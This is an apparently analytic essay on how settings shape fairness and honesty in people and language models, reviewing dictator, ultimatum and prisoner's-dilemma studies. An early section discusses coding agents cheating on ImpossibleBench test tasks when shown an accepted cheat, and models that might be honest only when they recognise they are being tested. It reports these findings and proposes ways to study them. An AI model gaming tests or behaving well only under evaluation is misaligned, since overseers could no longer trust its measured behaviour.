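In the basket game and the easy moral scenarios, the strongest models tested were among the steadiest. But weak models can also look steady. Gemma 3 270M, which has about 270 million parameters, chose the right option in the moral scenarios about half the time whatever text came first. It was already guessing, so a distracting story had nothing to disrupt. Floor effects like this are one reason to expect what Shaw and colleagues found, that size and susceptibility had no consistent relationship within families of models.

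In the grocery shop, preselecting a product influenced the three small models more than the three large ones, while the satisfaction label influenced the large models more. The label multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 108 for the large models and 18 for the small ones, although the first figure is very imprecise because some choice rates were close to 100%. High reasoning made agents less likely to keep the preselected product but slightly more likely to choose the labelled one.

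Halimeh and colleagues explain this with a theory of human thinking in which defaults influence fast, automatic judgments and social information influences slower, deliberate ones. A simpler explanation is that stronger models and longer reasoning make better use of information. A satisfaction rating contains some information, while a preselected box contains hardly any. This would also explain why capable coding agents responded so strongly to an accepted cheat, which contained a good deal of information about how to pass.

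If this is right, we should expect further progress to make models less sensitive to arbitrary details of presentation, but not to make them honest when they can see that dishonesty works. This explanation is plausible, but each study tested only a few models, and differences in training could also explain the results. Claude Opus 5.5 also shows that a capable model can see how to cheat and still refuse.

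### Recognising a test

A participant who guesses what an experiment is about may stop behaving naturally, as some of Milgram's participants may have done. Models have another way to guess, because their training text may include descriptions of the experiment.

A model's recognition of an experiment could bias the results in either direction. A model that has read about default effects might reproduce the textbook result or avoid the default as a trap. A model that treats a task as an exercise might cheat because nothing seems to be at stake, or behave well because someone seems likely to check.

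None of these four experiments varied whether the task looked like a test, which matters most for Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record. Vaid took the programming problems from ImpossibleBench, a published set designed to measure this kind of cheating, and the instructions stated what an honest agent should do. A reliably honest model would report the faulty test every time, but so would a model that recognised the benchmark and was honest only when it was being tested.

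To tell whether the accepted cheat's effect depends on the model recognising a test, a researcher would need four groups of runs, with and without the cheat, in a task that looks like a benchmark and in one that looks like ordinary work. If the cheat has the same effect in both tasks, recognition doesn't matter much for that cue. Asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test is less useful because the question suggests the answer. Its written reasoning is only a partial check because, as Vaid notes, it can omit what caused the behaviour.

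The grocery-shop experiment on people included a similar test in its second round, which had 1,042 participants. The researchers told about half of them that they would have to explain their choices in writing and that a committee of experts would rate their arguments. These participants spent longer in the shop than the others, 181 seconds on average compared with 148, but the nudges influenced both groups about as much. Researchers could give the browser agents the same warning, which would allow a fairer comparison with people than switching the agents' reasoning on and off.

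## How people's fairness changes with the setting

Economists measure fairness with games in which people divide real money under simple rules. A researcher can change one rule or one word and measure in dollars how the split changes, which also makes the games easy to repeat with language models. Some researchers have had the same people play several games, which provides evidence on whether someone who is fair in one setting is fair in the next.

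### Four games and a typical gift

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the split, in which case neither gets anything. A selfish player therefore has a reason to offer a decent share in the ultimatum game, but no reason to give anything in the dictator game.

The other two games are about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. The public-goods game extends this to a group. For example, each of four players might have $10 and decide how much to put into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the players. A dollar in the pot brings the group two dollars but returns only 50 cents to the player who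 put it in.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the published dictator experiments and found that people gave away about 28% of the money on average. This is much less than the even split that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found typical of language models. The average describes few people, since about 36% gave nothing and 17% gave exactly half. The average also depends heavily on seemingly minor details of the game.

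### Adding an option to take

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) started with a standard version of the game, in which two students each received $5 and one of them, the dictator, received another $5 and could give any part of it to the other. In two more versions, the dictator could also take money from the other student, up to $1 in the first and up to $5 in the second. Different students played each version.

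| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after earning the money | 6% | −$1.00 |

Half of the giving disappeared when dictators could take a single dollar, even though a generous person could have ignored that option. When they could take up to five dollars, nearly all of the giving disappeared, and the median dictator took $4.50.

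In the last version, both students first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, for which the dictator earned $10 and the other student $5. Two-thirds of these dictators neither gave nor took money. They seem to have thought that people should keep what they had worked for.

List suggests that people infer what is expected of them from the options they are given. When a dictator can only give, keeping everything is the most selfish choice available, and an experimenter who hands someone money and asks whether they would like to share it implies that they should. Keeping only one's own money seems less selfish when the dictator could also have taken $5 from the other player.

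Nicholas Bardsley (2008) independently found the same pattern. List describes Bardsley's version as letting dictators give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel's pooled analysis at first seemed to contradict these findings, because it showed no significant effect of an option to take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked the analysis and traced the discrepancy to how Engel had coded those experiments. In their reanalysis, the option clearly reduced giving.

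### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other player would get four more.

In a second version, the dictator's own payoffs were the same, but a coin toss had decided whether the other player's payoffs were as above or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out, but about half didn't. When A was the selfish option, only 37% chose B, and all of them had clicked. More than a third of people seem to have been fair only when they couldn't avoid knowing how their choice would affect the other player.

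Laziness probably doesn't explain why some dictators didn't click to learn the payoffs. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had dictators open one of two folders, so that learning the payoffs took no more effort than not learning them. The share who chose B still fell from 78% to 22%, though each group had only nine dictators.

The true effect is probably smaller than either experiment suggests. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combined 56 comparisons covering 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information when they could. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. This drop is less than half the one that Dana and colleagues found.

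An effect of 15.6 points is still hard to reconcile with a simple concern for others. Being able to avoid learning the outcome gives nobody a reason to be less fair, and anyone who cared only about the outcome would want to know it.

### Earned roles and secrecy

Some of the largest changes in fairness in the early experiments came from how a player got the powerful role. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment in which pairs of people bargained face to face over $14. The experimenter randomly chose one person in each pair to get $12 if the two failed to agree. All 12 pairs split the money evenly, so each person chosen took $7 instead of $12. In a later experiment, people won the role in a contest, and the instructions told both players that the winner had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs split the money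 evenly.

Hoffman and colleagues found something similar in ultimatum games over $10. When they assigned roles without a contest and asked proposers to divide the money, more than 85% offered at least $4. When proposers won their role in a quiz on current events and made their offers as sellers naming a price, fewer than 45% offered that much.

The researchers also suspected that dictators gave partly to impress the experimenter, who in earlier studies always knew what each person had done, so they designed a double-blind version. Each dictator received an unmarked envelope, opened it inside a large cardboard box, and swapped as many of its ten $1 bills as they liked for slips of blank paper. Two of the 14 envelopes contained only paper from the start, so a recipient who got no money couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept it.

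Of the 36 dictators who had money, two-thirds left nothing, and only two left exactly $5. One left $9, which Hoffman and colleagues call enigmatic. They conclude that people give mainly out of concern for what others will think.

Besides increasing secrecy, however, the procedure introduced blank paper and decoy envelopes, which may have made the task feel like a puzzle about hiding money. A concern for reputation also doesn't explain why a third of dictators still gave something when nobody could ever find out.

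Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, removed most of the remaining generosity by having dictators earn the money and then divide it in secret. More than nine in ten gave nothing.

Many people think it is fair to keep more of the money if they worked for it. Being unobserved doesn't justify keeping more, so the effect of secrecy is stronger evidence against the idea that people simply value fair outcomes than the effect of having earned the money.

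### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

The name of a game can also change how much people cooperate. In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group heard it called the Wall Street Game and half the Community Game, or a Hebrew equivalent, with identical payoffs. Cooperation in the first round was about 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the community name, and it stayed higher in later rounds.

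Before the game, the students' dormitory advisers and the pilots' instructors, who knew the players well, predicted who would cooperate. They did no better than chance. They also underestimated the effect of the game's name. Even when the researchers drew attention to the name, the predictions moved by only 15 to 20 points.

A gap of 30 to 40 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of roughly .3 to .4, about the size of the famous situation effects that Funder and Ozer collected. Reputation's failure to predict cooperation is weaker evidence. If reputation correlated with a single choice at .20, about 60% of the players with a good reputation would cooperate, compared with about 40% of the others. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 200 players, and both samples were much smaller.

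*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen and colleagues, 2012) reproduced the effect of the name "community" when both players chose at the same time. The effect vanished when one player moved first and the other could see the move, and when only one player had a choice to make. The name apparently worked by changing what players expected from each other, not by making them kinder. Someone who expects a partner to cooperate has a better reason to cooperate, so the name was more relevant to the choice than it looks.

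### The same people in several games

Like Darley and Batson's study, nearly all the experiments so far put different people in each version, so they can't show whether the most generous people in one version would also have been the most generous in another.

In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand followed more than 1,400 people across games, analyzing thousands of their decisions. People who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games. The correlations were just as strong when the decisions were an average of 124 days apart. Cooperative players also described themselves as more helpful and put more effort into a helpful task that wasn't a game.

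This tendency may last for years. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014), in *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*, followed the same people in rural Vietnam from 2005 to 2011. Those who contributed more to build a local bridge also tended to contribute more in later experiments, including a public-goods game.

These studies establish that some people are consistently more cooperative than others. They provide less evidence about whether one person has a fixed taste for a particular division of money. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) tested this in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*. The same participants played an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a public-goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. The researchers used some of the choices to estimate how much each participant disliked getting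 more or less than others, then predicted the other choices from those estimates. The predictions were fairly good for the group as a whole but much worse for individuals.

Choices in the games predict behavior outside the laboratory even less well. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) had people play several games and then put them in situations where they could help someone or give to charity without knowing that it was part of the study. They also asked the participants about past good deeds. Choices in the games explained little of how people acted in those situations or of the good deeds they reported.

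This is partly because single acts predict one another poorly even when a trait is real. That explains the results when researchers watched people help or refuse to help, but it explains the reports of past behaviour less well, because those can sum up many acts.

Another reason is that people may give in a laboratory because they know they are in an experiment. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes an experiment at bus stops in Las Vegas. A stranger gave casino chips to people waiting there while a second stranger stood nearby. In two versions, the people did not know they were in an experiment, and none of the 60 gave the second stranger any chips. In a third version, people knew they were in an experiment, and some shared their chips.

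Although none of the 60 people gave anything, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, which is still far below the 64% who give something in ordinary dictator games. Generosity in the laboratory could still be genuine. Few people think that someone who gets a windfall in the street owes half of it to a bystander, but a participant whom an experimenter has just asked to divide some money may well think that sharing is expected.

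### Fixed preferences over payoffs

Economists first explained giving by assuming that people have stable preferences over who ends up with what. In a well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), a player who is ahead values an outcome at

own payoff − β × (own payoff − other player's payoff)

where β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. A second weight, α, measures in the same way how much the player dislikes being behind.

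The model explains why people turn down money in the ultimatum game. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* combined 85 estimates of the two weights from 26 articles and found an average α of 0.43. If someone with that α is offered $2 out of $10, accepting leaves them $6 behind and is worth 2 − 0.43 × 6, or about −0.6. Rejecting gives both players nothing and is worth 0, so they reject the offer. They would accept anything above about $2.30.

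List's results are much harder to explain with the model. In the standard version, a dictator who gives nothing ends up with $10 and the other student with $5. Giving a dollar costs the dictator $1 but narrows the gap by $2, so it changes the outcome's value to the dictator by 2β − 1. The model therefore predicts that a dictator with β above ½ will keep giving until both have $7.50, while one with β below ½ will give nothing and take as much as the rules allow.

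An option to take should therefore make selfish dictators richer without changing what generous ones give. The share who gave should have stayed near 71%, but it fell to 35% and then to 10%. Adding a dislike of taking to the model would explain why some dictators held back from taking, but not why others stopped giving.

### A stable wish to follow the norm

The other explanation is that people want to do what is considered appropriate, which differs from one setting to another. Cristina Bicchieri developed this idea in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She argues that people follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others think they should follow it too. If either belief changes, a person may stop sharing without becoming less principled.

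Explaining behavior by a norm is circular if we infer the norm from that same behavior, because norm-following can then explain anything. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) avoided this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* by measuring the norm separately from the behavior. They described dictator games to people who weren't playing them and asked how socially appropriate each possible choice was. Raters earned money if their answer matched the most common one, so they had a reason to report the shared view rather than their own.

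The raters judged the same final division differently depending on whether the dictator had arrived at it by giving or by taking. Krupka and Weber then assumed that a dictator values each choice at

money kept + weight × appropriateness

and found that this predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the game, including some that other researchers had published earlier. The weight on appropriateness was much the same from one experiment to another.

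An invented example shows how a constant weight can produce changing behaviour. A dictator has $10 and the other player has $5. In the first version, the dictator can give $5 or do nothing. In the second, the dictator can also take $5. On a scale from −1 to 1, people rate giving $5 at 1 and taking $5 at −1. They rate doing nothing at −1 in the first version and at 0.5 in the second.

| | Weight on appropriateness | Can only give | Can give or take |
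|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $4 | Gives $5 | Does nothing |
| Ben | $3 | Gives $5 | Takes $5 |
| Carla | $1 | Does nothing | Takes $5 |

In the first version, giving is worth 5 + 4 = 9 to Anna and keeping everything is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so she gives. In the second, giving is still worth 9, but doing nothing is worth 10 + 2 = 12 and taking is worth 15 − 4 = 11, so she does nothing. Ben cares a little less about appropriateness. Taking is worth 12 to him and doing nothing is worth 11.5, so he takes.

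Anna and Ben are each still willing to give up as much money as before to act appropriately. That willingness is as much a trait as generosity would be, because it lasts and differs from person to person. Someone who recorded only the gifts would miss it and see two generous people stop giving, and one of them start taking.

The same disposition could also help explain why people's generosity correlates so weakly across settings. In a poker game among friends, nobody expects the winner to hand back the money. Anna would keep her winnings because that is how poker works, and Carla would keep hers because she likes money. A researcher who compared them only at the poker table would find no difference.

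### How well the norm explanation holds up

Krupka and Weber's constant weight is an average over groups of different people, so it doesn't show that any individual's weight stays the same. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) came closer to showing this in *Norms Make Preferences Social*. Their participants guided a figure across a screen past several red traffic lights. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green, but waiting cost money and nobody enforced the rule. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured how much people cared about rules by how long they waited, and found that this was related to how they played dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games. Waiting at an imaginary traffic light benefits nobody, so a taste for equal payoffs can't explain the connection.

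*Do people care about social context?* (Anna Dreber and colleagues, 2013) reports three large experiments in which labels like "Community Game" had no effect on how much dictators gave. If such labels signal a norm of sharing, they should have made dictators more generous. Names may matter only when a player has to guess what someone else will do. That agrees with Bicchieri's first condition, but it is also a reason not to assume that any suggestive word invokes a norm.

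Peysakhovich and colleagues also found that cooperative people were no more likely than others to punish those who broke a norm. This suggests that "caring about norms" covers more than one disposition, since plenty of people follow rules without wanting to police them.

Secrecy and chosen ignorance are the hardest cases, because people probably don't think selfishness becomes appropriate when nobody is looking. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that someone may feel free to act selfishly when others can't hold them to account, even if the norm hasn't changed. They propose that having an excuse changes how binding the norm seems, how guilty people expect to feel, and how bad they expect to look. In their theory, excuses most affect people with a particular combination of concern for others and concern for their own image.

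If that is right, some of what looks like a wish to follow norms is a wish to be seen following them. That second wish could also be a stable disposition. A person who has it would always share the money when someone is watching and keep it when nobody is, so anyone who judged them only by their behavior while watched would call them fair.

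## How models' fairness changes with the setting

Language models have now played most of these games, and their fairness also changes with the setting. Like people, a model may be responding to what is appropriate in each setting. But it may also be reacting to wording that is irrelevant to the choice, or repeating results from its training text, since economists have written about these games for decades.

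### The dictator game

Einwiller and colleagues gave eight models the dictator game in ten neutral wordings, up to ten times each, usually with $10 to divide. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, which could be a currency, litres of water or kilograms of rice. An even split was the most common choice for most models, whatever the researchers changed. Models that chose a different split usually gave away more than half, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen 2.5 tended to keep the money.

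People give much less, about 28% on average in laboratory games and 31% in a large collection of online games that *Playing with words* (2021) cites. But a person who shares the $10 has less to spend, while a model loses nothing. A hundred answers from one model also measure the same individual repeatedly, whereas the human average combines many people, about one in six of whom split the money evenly. So a model that always gives half may behave much like some people, even though it gives more than the average person.

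Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. DeepSeek V3 mostly did too, but Einwiller and colleagues call it stable in every setting while also listing it among the models that became markedly more generous under the long system prompt from DeepSeek's own chatbot. Their descriptions of Llama 3 conflict in a similar way. The results for Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini are clearer. Both gave more under the long prompts from DeepSeek and Grok. Short prompts such as "You are an assistant" made little difference to most models.

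Gemini was the most erratic. It tended to give away a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people give a smaller share. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". A single word can change people's choices too. In the all-or-nothing dictator game in *The power of moral words* (2019), people were far more likely to choose the generous option when the instructions called it "demand" rather than "boost". But those words describe the act differently, while "BTC" and "Bitcoin" are two names for the same thing, so no norm of fairness could justify treating them differently.

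### Allies, enemies and competitors

Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels made a larger change to the wording of a prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played ten rounds, with one copy moving first in each round. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 8 cents if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 28 cents. In the neutral instructions, the players were together in an experiment. In other versions, they had a joint enemy or competed in a market. The table shows how often the models cooperated, next to results from an earlier experiment in which people played once.

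| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competitors | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

Competition probably lowered cooperation more for GPT-4 than for people, but not necessarily by much. In the first round, GPT-4 cooperated more than 90% of the time under the neutral instructions and between 50% and 70% of the time as a competitor, a drop of somewhere between 20 and 50 percentage points. The drop for people was 17 points. GPT-4's average over ten rounds fell by 58 points, but one refusal can provoke others in later rounds, so the first round is a better comparison with people.

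The market version also changed what cooperation meant, because its instructions described mutual cooperation as exploiting customers and sharing a monopoly profit. A model trained not to help with price-fixing would have a good reason to refuse, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have reacted more strongly because its training made its answers more "normative". The joint-enemy result is harder to explain this way. A common enemy is, if anything, a reason to cooperate, yet GPT-4's cooperation fell by 24 points while people's barely changed.

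In a second experiment, 304 pairs played with GPT-4 moving first and a student in Cologne moving second. Cooperation was lower than between two copies of GPT-4. The competitive wording no longer made GPT-4 less cooperative, and the joint-enemy wording made it about 16 points more cooperative than the neutral wording. The students' choices hardly varied with the wording.

The same description can therefore change one model's behavior in opposite directions depending on its partner. Some of this was probably retaliation. When there was a joint enemy, 32% of students refused to cooperate in the first round, compared with 41% under neutral instructions, so GPT-4 had less to retaliate against. Refusing also cost the students money. Under neutral instructions, those who refused in the first round earned 102 cents in total, compared with 169 for those who cooperated.

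### Higher stakes

*Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always refused to cooperate in one-shot games. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 cooperated almost perfectly. A player who cares about future earnings would behave in much the same way, because a repeated game gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Differences in the instructions may also have contributed.

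Polachek and colleagues mainly studied the effect of stakes. In a Japanese experiment, 162 students had cooperated less as the amount at stake rose from 100 to 200 to 400 yen. None of the four models showed this decline. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 refused about as often at every amount, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at the highest stake than at the lowest.

The order of the games affected cooperation more than the stakes did. Each request contained three games with different stakes, and all the models except DeepSeek-R1 cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, whatever the stakes. A researcher who always listed the stakes from lowest to highest would have seen cooperation fall as the stakes rose, as it does in humans, and could have mistaken this for sensitivity to money.

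The human result is not a firm standard either. The Japanese researchers found that stakes had no effect when different people played for different amounts. One study of television game shows found no important effect, while two others found less cooperation when more money was at stake.

### Responding to a partner

A partner's past behavior is often a good reason to treat them differently, so a fair player should respond to it. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) studied this with a trust game in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*. A sender has 12 points and can send some to a receiver. The experimenter triples the points sent, and the receiver can return any amount. Ou and colleagues compared GPT-4, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with 82 women from an earlier experiment.

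In a single round, models and people both sent about half their points, but the models returned 23% to 32% of what they had, while people returned 17%. Over six rounds with the same partner, the women responded strongly to how they were treated. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, the sender sent about 14 points more in the next round. After the same increase, the models sent between about 2 points less and 0.3 points more.

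This is weak evidence that models ignore their partners. In each request, a model played both sides of five whole games, so it may have been making up plausible results rather than responding to a partner. The chatbots also date from the winter of 2023–24.

Newer models reacted much more strongly when they had to respond to a particular move. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, 50 times per outcome. All five always or almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation. If they had cooperated and the other player had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o always defected in the next round, while Llama 3.3 still cooperated 13 times out of 50.

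The models were less sensitive to how long the game would last. People tend to cooperate less when a game is more likely to end soon. Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted in roughly this way, but Claude and Llama didn't react. When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 refused to cooperate in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Pal and colleagues see the others' cooperation as a failure to exploit the opponent. That is correct if only points matter, but a fair-minded person might also keep cooperating with a partner who had cooperated nine times.

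A single added sentence could override these habits. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o refused to cooperate almost every time when told to maximise their own points. This follows the instruction poorly when the partner returns cooperation, because mutual cooperation was worth 3 points a round and mutual refusal only 1. The models seem to have taken the instruction as a cue to be selfish without working out what would earn the most points.

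### Pre-filled answers

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how seven models respond when someone has already filled in a number for them. In one game, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which pays less per token as the group takes more. The group does best if each player takes about 11, but self-interested players would each take about 18. In the other game, each player contributes between 0 and 30 to a common fund, and everyone loses 90% of what they kept if the total is below 60.

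The researchers measured each default's **net pull**, the amount by which filling in a number raises the probability that the model chooses it:

net pull = probability with the number filled in − probability without it

When the game showed 26 tokens with the sentence "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want", GPT-5.4 took 26 with probability .27. When the sentence was "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another", which means almost the same thing, the probability was .88. The net pull of each sentence is its probability minus the probability that GPT-5.4 would take 26 if nobody had filled in a number. Because the same starting figure is subtracted from both, the net pulls differ by .61 whatever that figure is.

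Telling models to choose whatever number they preferred weakened the default's average net pull in both games, from .53 to .42 for the shared resource and from .41 to .15 for the fund. This change is easier to defend than the one in GPT-5.4, because the instruction suggests that the default isn't a recommendation.

Defaults also had a larger effect when they went against a model's usual choice. Some of this difference is a ceiling effect like the one in the basket game, because the probability of a model's usual choice has less room to rise.

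Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that susceptibility to defaults depends on the combination of prompt and model, and that wording matters more than which model is playing. The second claim can be checked by applying the additive model to the probabilities they published for the shared resource. The table divides up the variation in the probability of taking the pre-filled number, across four wordings and the six models with complete data for that number.

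| Source of variation | 18 filled in | 26 filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.5% | 63.1% |
| Wording | 64.5% | 16.4% |
| Model-by-wording interaction | 29.0% | 20.5% |

Whether a model accepted the default depended mostly on the wording when the default was 18 and mostly on the model when it was 26. Most models accepted 18, roughly the self-interested choice, unless the wording encouraged them to pick their own number. Neither self-interest nor fairness gives a reason to choose 26, and the models differed widely in how often they accepted it. GPT-5.1 did so at least 92% of the time under every wording, and Llama 3.3 at most 1% of the time. Llama's refusal of 26 was as consistent as a trait could be in this test, even though its probability of accepting 18 fell from 99% to 0% when the wording encouraged it to pick its own number.

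The results also depend on the game. Under the first wording, GPT-5.4's average net pull was higher than Llama's for the shared resource (.63 versus .35) but lower for the fund (.04 versus .97). A test with one game and one wording would therefore rank these models unreliably.

People had played nearly the same shared-resource game. When the cooperative number, 11, was filled in as the default, people's average first choice moved 44% of the way from its usual level to the default, while models averaged 110%, slightly past it. When the selfish number, 23, was filled in, people's average first choice moved 63% of the way and models averaged 59%. Models were much easier than people to move towards the cooperative number and about as easy to move towards the selfish one.

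The models also had to answer without explaining themselves, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models. GPT-5 was much less likely to accept a default in the basket game when it reasoned first, so these figures may overstate how easily a reasoning model would follow a pre-filled number.

### The option to take and the option not to know

The most revealing human experiments used versions of the dictator game in which the dictator could take money from the other player or avoid learning how a choice would affect that player. Both options make many people less fair, but there seem to be no published results from a model that played either version itself.

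In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 predicted how people's behavior in the dictator game would change if they could take money as well as give it. It predicted that the share who give something would fall from 77% to 56%, and the share who split evenly from 24% to 9%. It got the direction right but overestimated people's generosity. It predicted an average gift of about 18% of the money, whereas the real dictators took about 17% on average.

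This prediction makes the missing experiment harder to interpret. If a model stopped giving when it could take, it might be following a norm, as people seem to do, or repeating descriptions of people's behavior from its training data. If it kept splitting evenly, the result would be clearer, because it would suggest a fixed preference for equal outcomes, which most people don't seem to have.

*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, a study registered for 2026, tests how a language model responds to the option not to know. The model plays the game under several sets of reasoning instructions, and people separately judge how appropriate each choice is. The idea is that people avoid the information partly to protect their self-image, which a model may not have. If the model also avoids it, self-image may not be needed to explain the avoidance, but the model could also be imitating people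 who have one.

### Norms, memory or wording

If models mainly repeated published results, they should resemble people more closely than they do. Their even splits, their insensitivity to stakes and GPT-4's reaction to a joint enemy all differ from the human findings. A model could still have learned from other writing, or from post-training, that an even split is the right answer.

Memory is a more plausible explanation when a model reproduces a human finding. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3, gave more in the dictator game when they induced sadness, as some studies of people have found. But it may have been acting out what it had read, like the models told to imagine a divorce. When the prompt described fear, the model turned down essentially every gamble, which is far more extreme than how people react. They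 also induced emotions by directly altering the model's internal activity, which generally produced milder and more human-like changes, but less reliably.

Researchers can disguise a well-known experiment so that a model is less able to rely on its memory of it. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Milgram's experiment that replaced the original story with one about sleepiness and driving. An early GPT model obeyed 75% of the time, compared with 65% of the people in Milgram's study. Pal and colleagues disguised their experiment less. They called the options L and R, but their main test kept the textbook payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which a model may well recognise.

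In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) hid the prisoner's dilemma in thousands of new stories written by Llama 3.3. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral parties in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Moving a story from the real world to an imaginary one made no difference on average, but it lowered GPT-4o's cooperation from 98% to 37% in stories about allies in fifth-century politics.

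The preference for allies looks like an ordinary social norm, and these stories couldn't have been in a model's training data. The large drop is harder to interpret, because the stories may not have kept the structure of the game. In the published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan terms. A model might choose flexible terms to help poor countries, but the researchers would record that choice as a decision about cooperation.

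Another approach is to invent games whose results can't have been in the models' training data. Cera Palatsi and colleagues first compared three small models with more than 500 people on 121 combinations of payoffs. Llama 3.1 followed the human pattern closely, while Qwen 2.5 played much as a purely self-interested player would. They then used the models to predict behavior for payoffs that the original experiment hadn't covered, and registered the predictions so that others could test them on people.

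How closely Llama matched people depended heavily on how the researchers collected its answers. When Llama had to answer with a single letter, its cooperation looked almost random. It clearly followed the human pattern only after the researchers guided it through the reasoning and used another model to filter out responses with logical errors. This shows that Llama can produce human-like choices under those conditions, but not that it would do so in ordinary use.

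The evidence so far suggests that norms, memory and wording all affect how fairly models act. Norms could explain GPT-4's reluctance to join a cartel and GPT-4o's preference for allies, while Gemini's reaction to "BTC" and GPT-5.4's reaction to the two pre-filled sentences are hard to explain except by wording. The role of memory is the hardest to confirm, because a model that has learned a norm from people will often match the published results even if it hasn't memorized them.

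Krupka and Weber's method, designed for people, could help separate these explanations. A researcher would invent a game, write several versions of it, and ask fresh copies of a model to rate how appropriate each option is. Other copies, which hadn't seen the ratings, would then play. If the model follows norms, its choices should change when the ratings change and stay the same when only the wording does. If choices change while the ratings stay the same, wording is the likelier cause. The game would have to be new because published results could influence both the ratings and the choices.

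## How far roles, training and internal features fix behaviour

The experiments described so far changed the setting and recorded what a person or model did. Researchers have also tried to change the agent's own tendencies by assigning a role, providing therapy or further training, or, in models, adjusting the internal numbers directly. Some of these changes end when the reminder or prompt does, while others last, so the closest human counterpart of a prompt is a reminder and that of training is therapy.

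### Reminding bankers of their job

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss could earn them $20. Beforehand, about half answered questions about their job, and the others about everyday matters such as watching television.

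Nobody could tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports should average about 50% winning tosses. The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about their job reported 58.2%. If people lied only about losing tosses, the second group lied about roughly one in six of them. Because the sample was small, the true effect of the job questions could be from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

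In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal asks whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts people who already are. Bankers in the comparison group, who were not reminded of their jobs, were nearly honest. This suggests the first, since dishonest recruits should have cheated without a reminder. Cohn and colleagues also found that similar reminders did not increase cheating among students or employees in other industries.

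Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant rise in dishonesty. Cohn and colleagues replied that the banks willing to take part may have been unusually honest. That is possible, but if the effect depends on which bank agrees to take part, the original result is weak evidence about bankers in general.

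According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the researchers proposed that bankers take an oath, as doctors do. An oath would also be a reminder, but the experiment did not measure how long a reminder's effect lasts.

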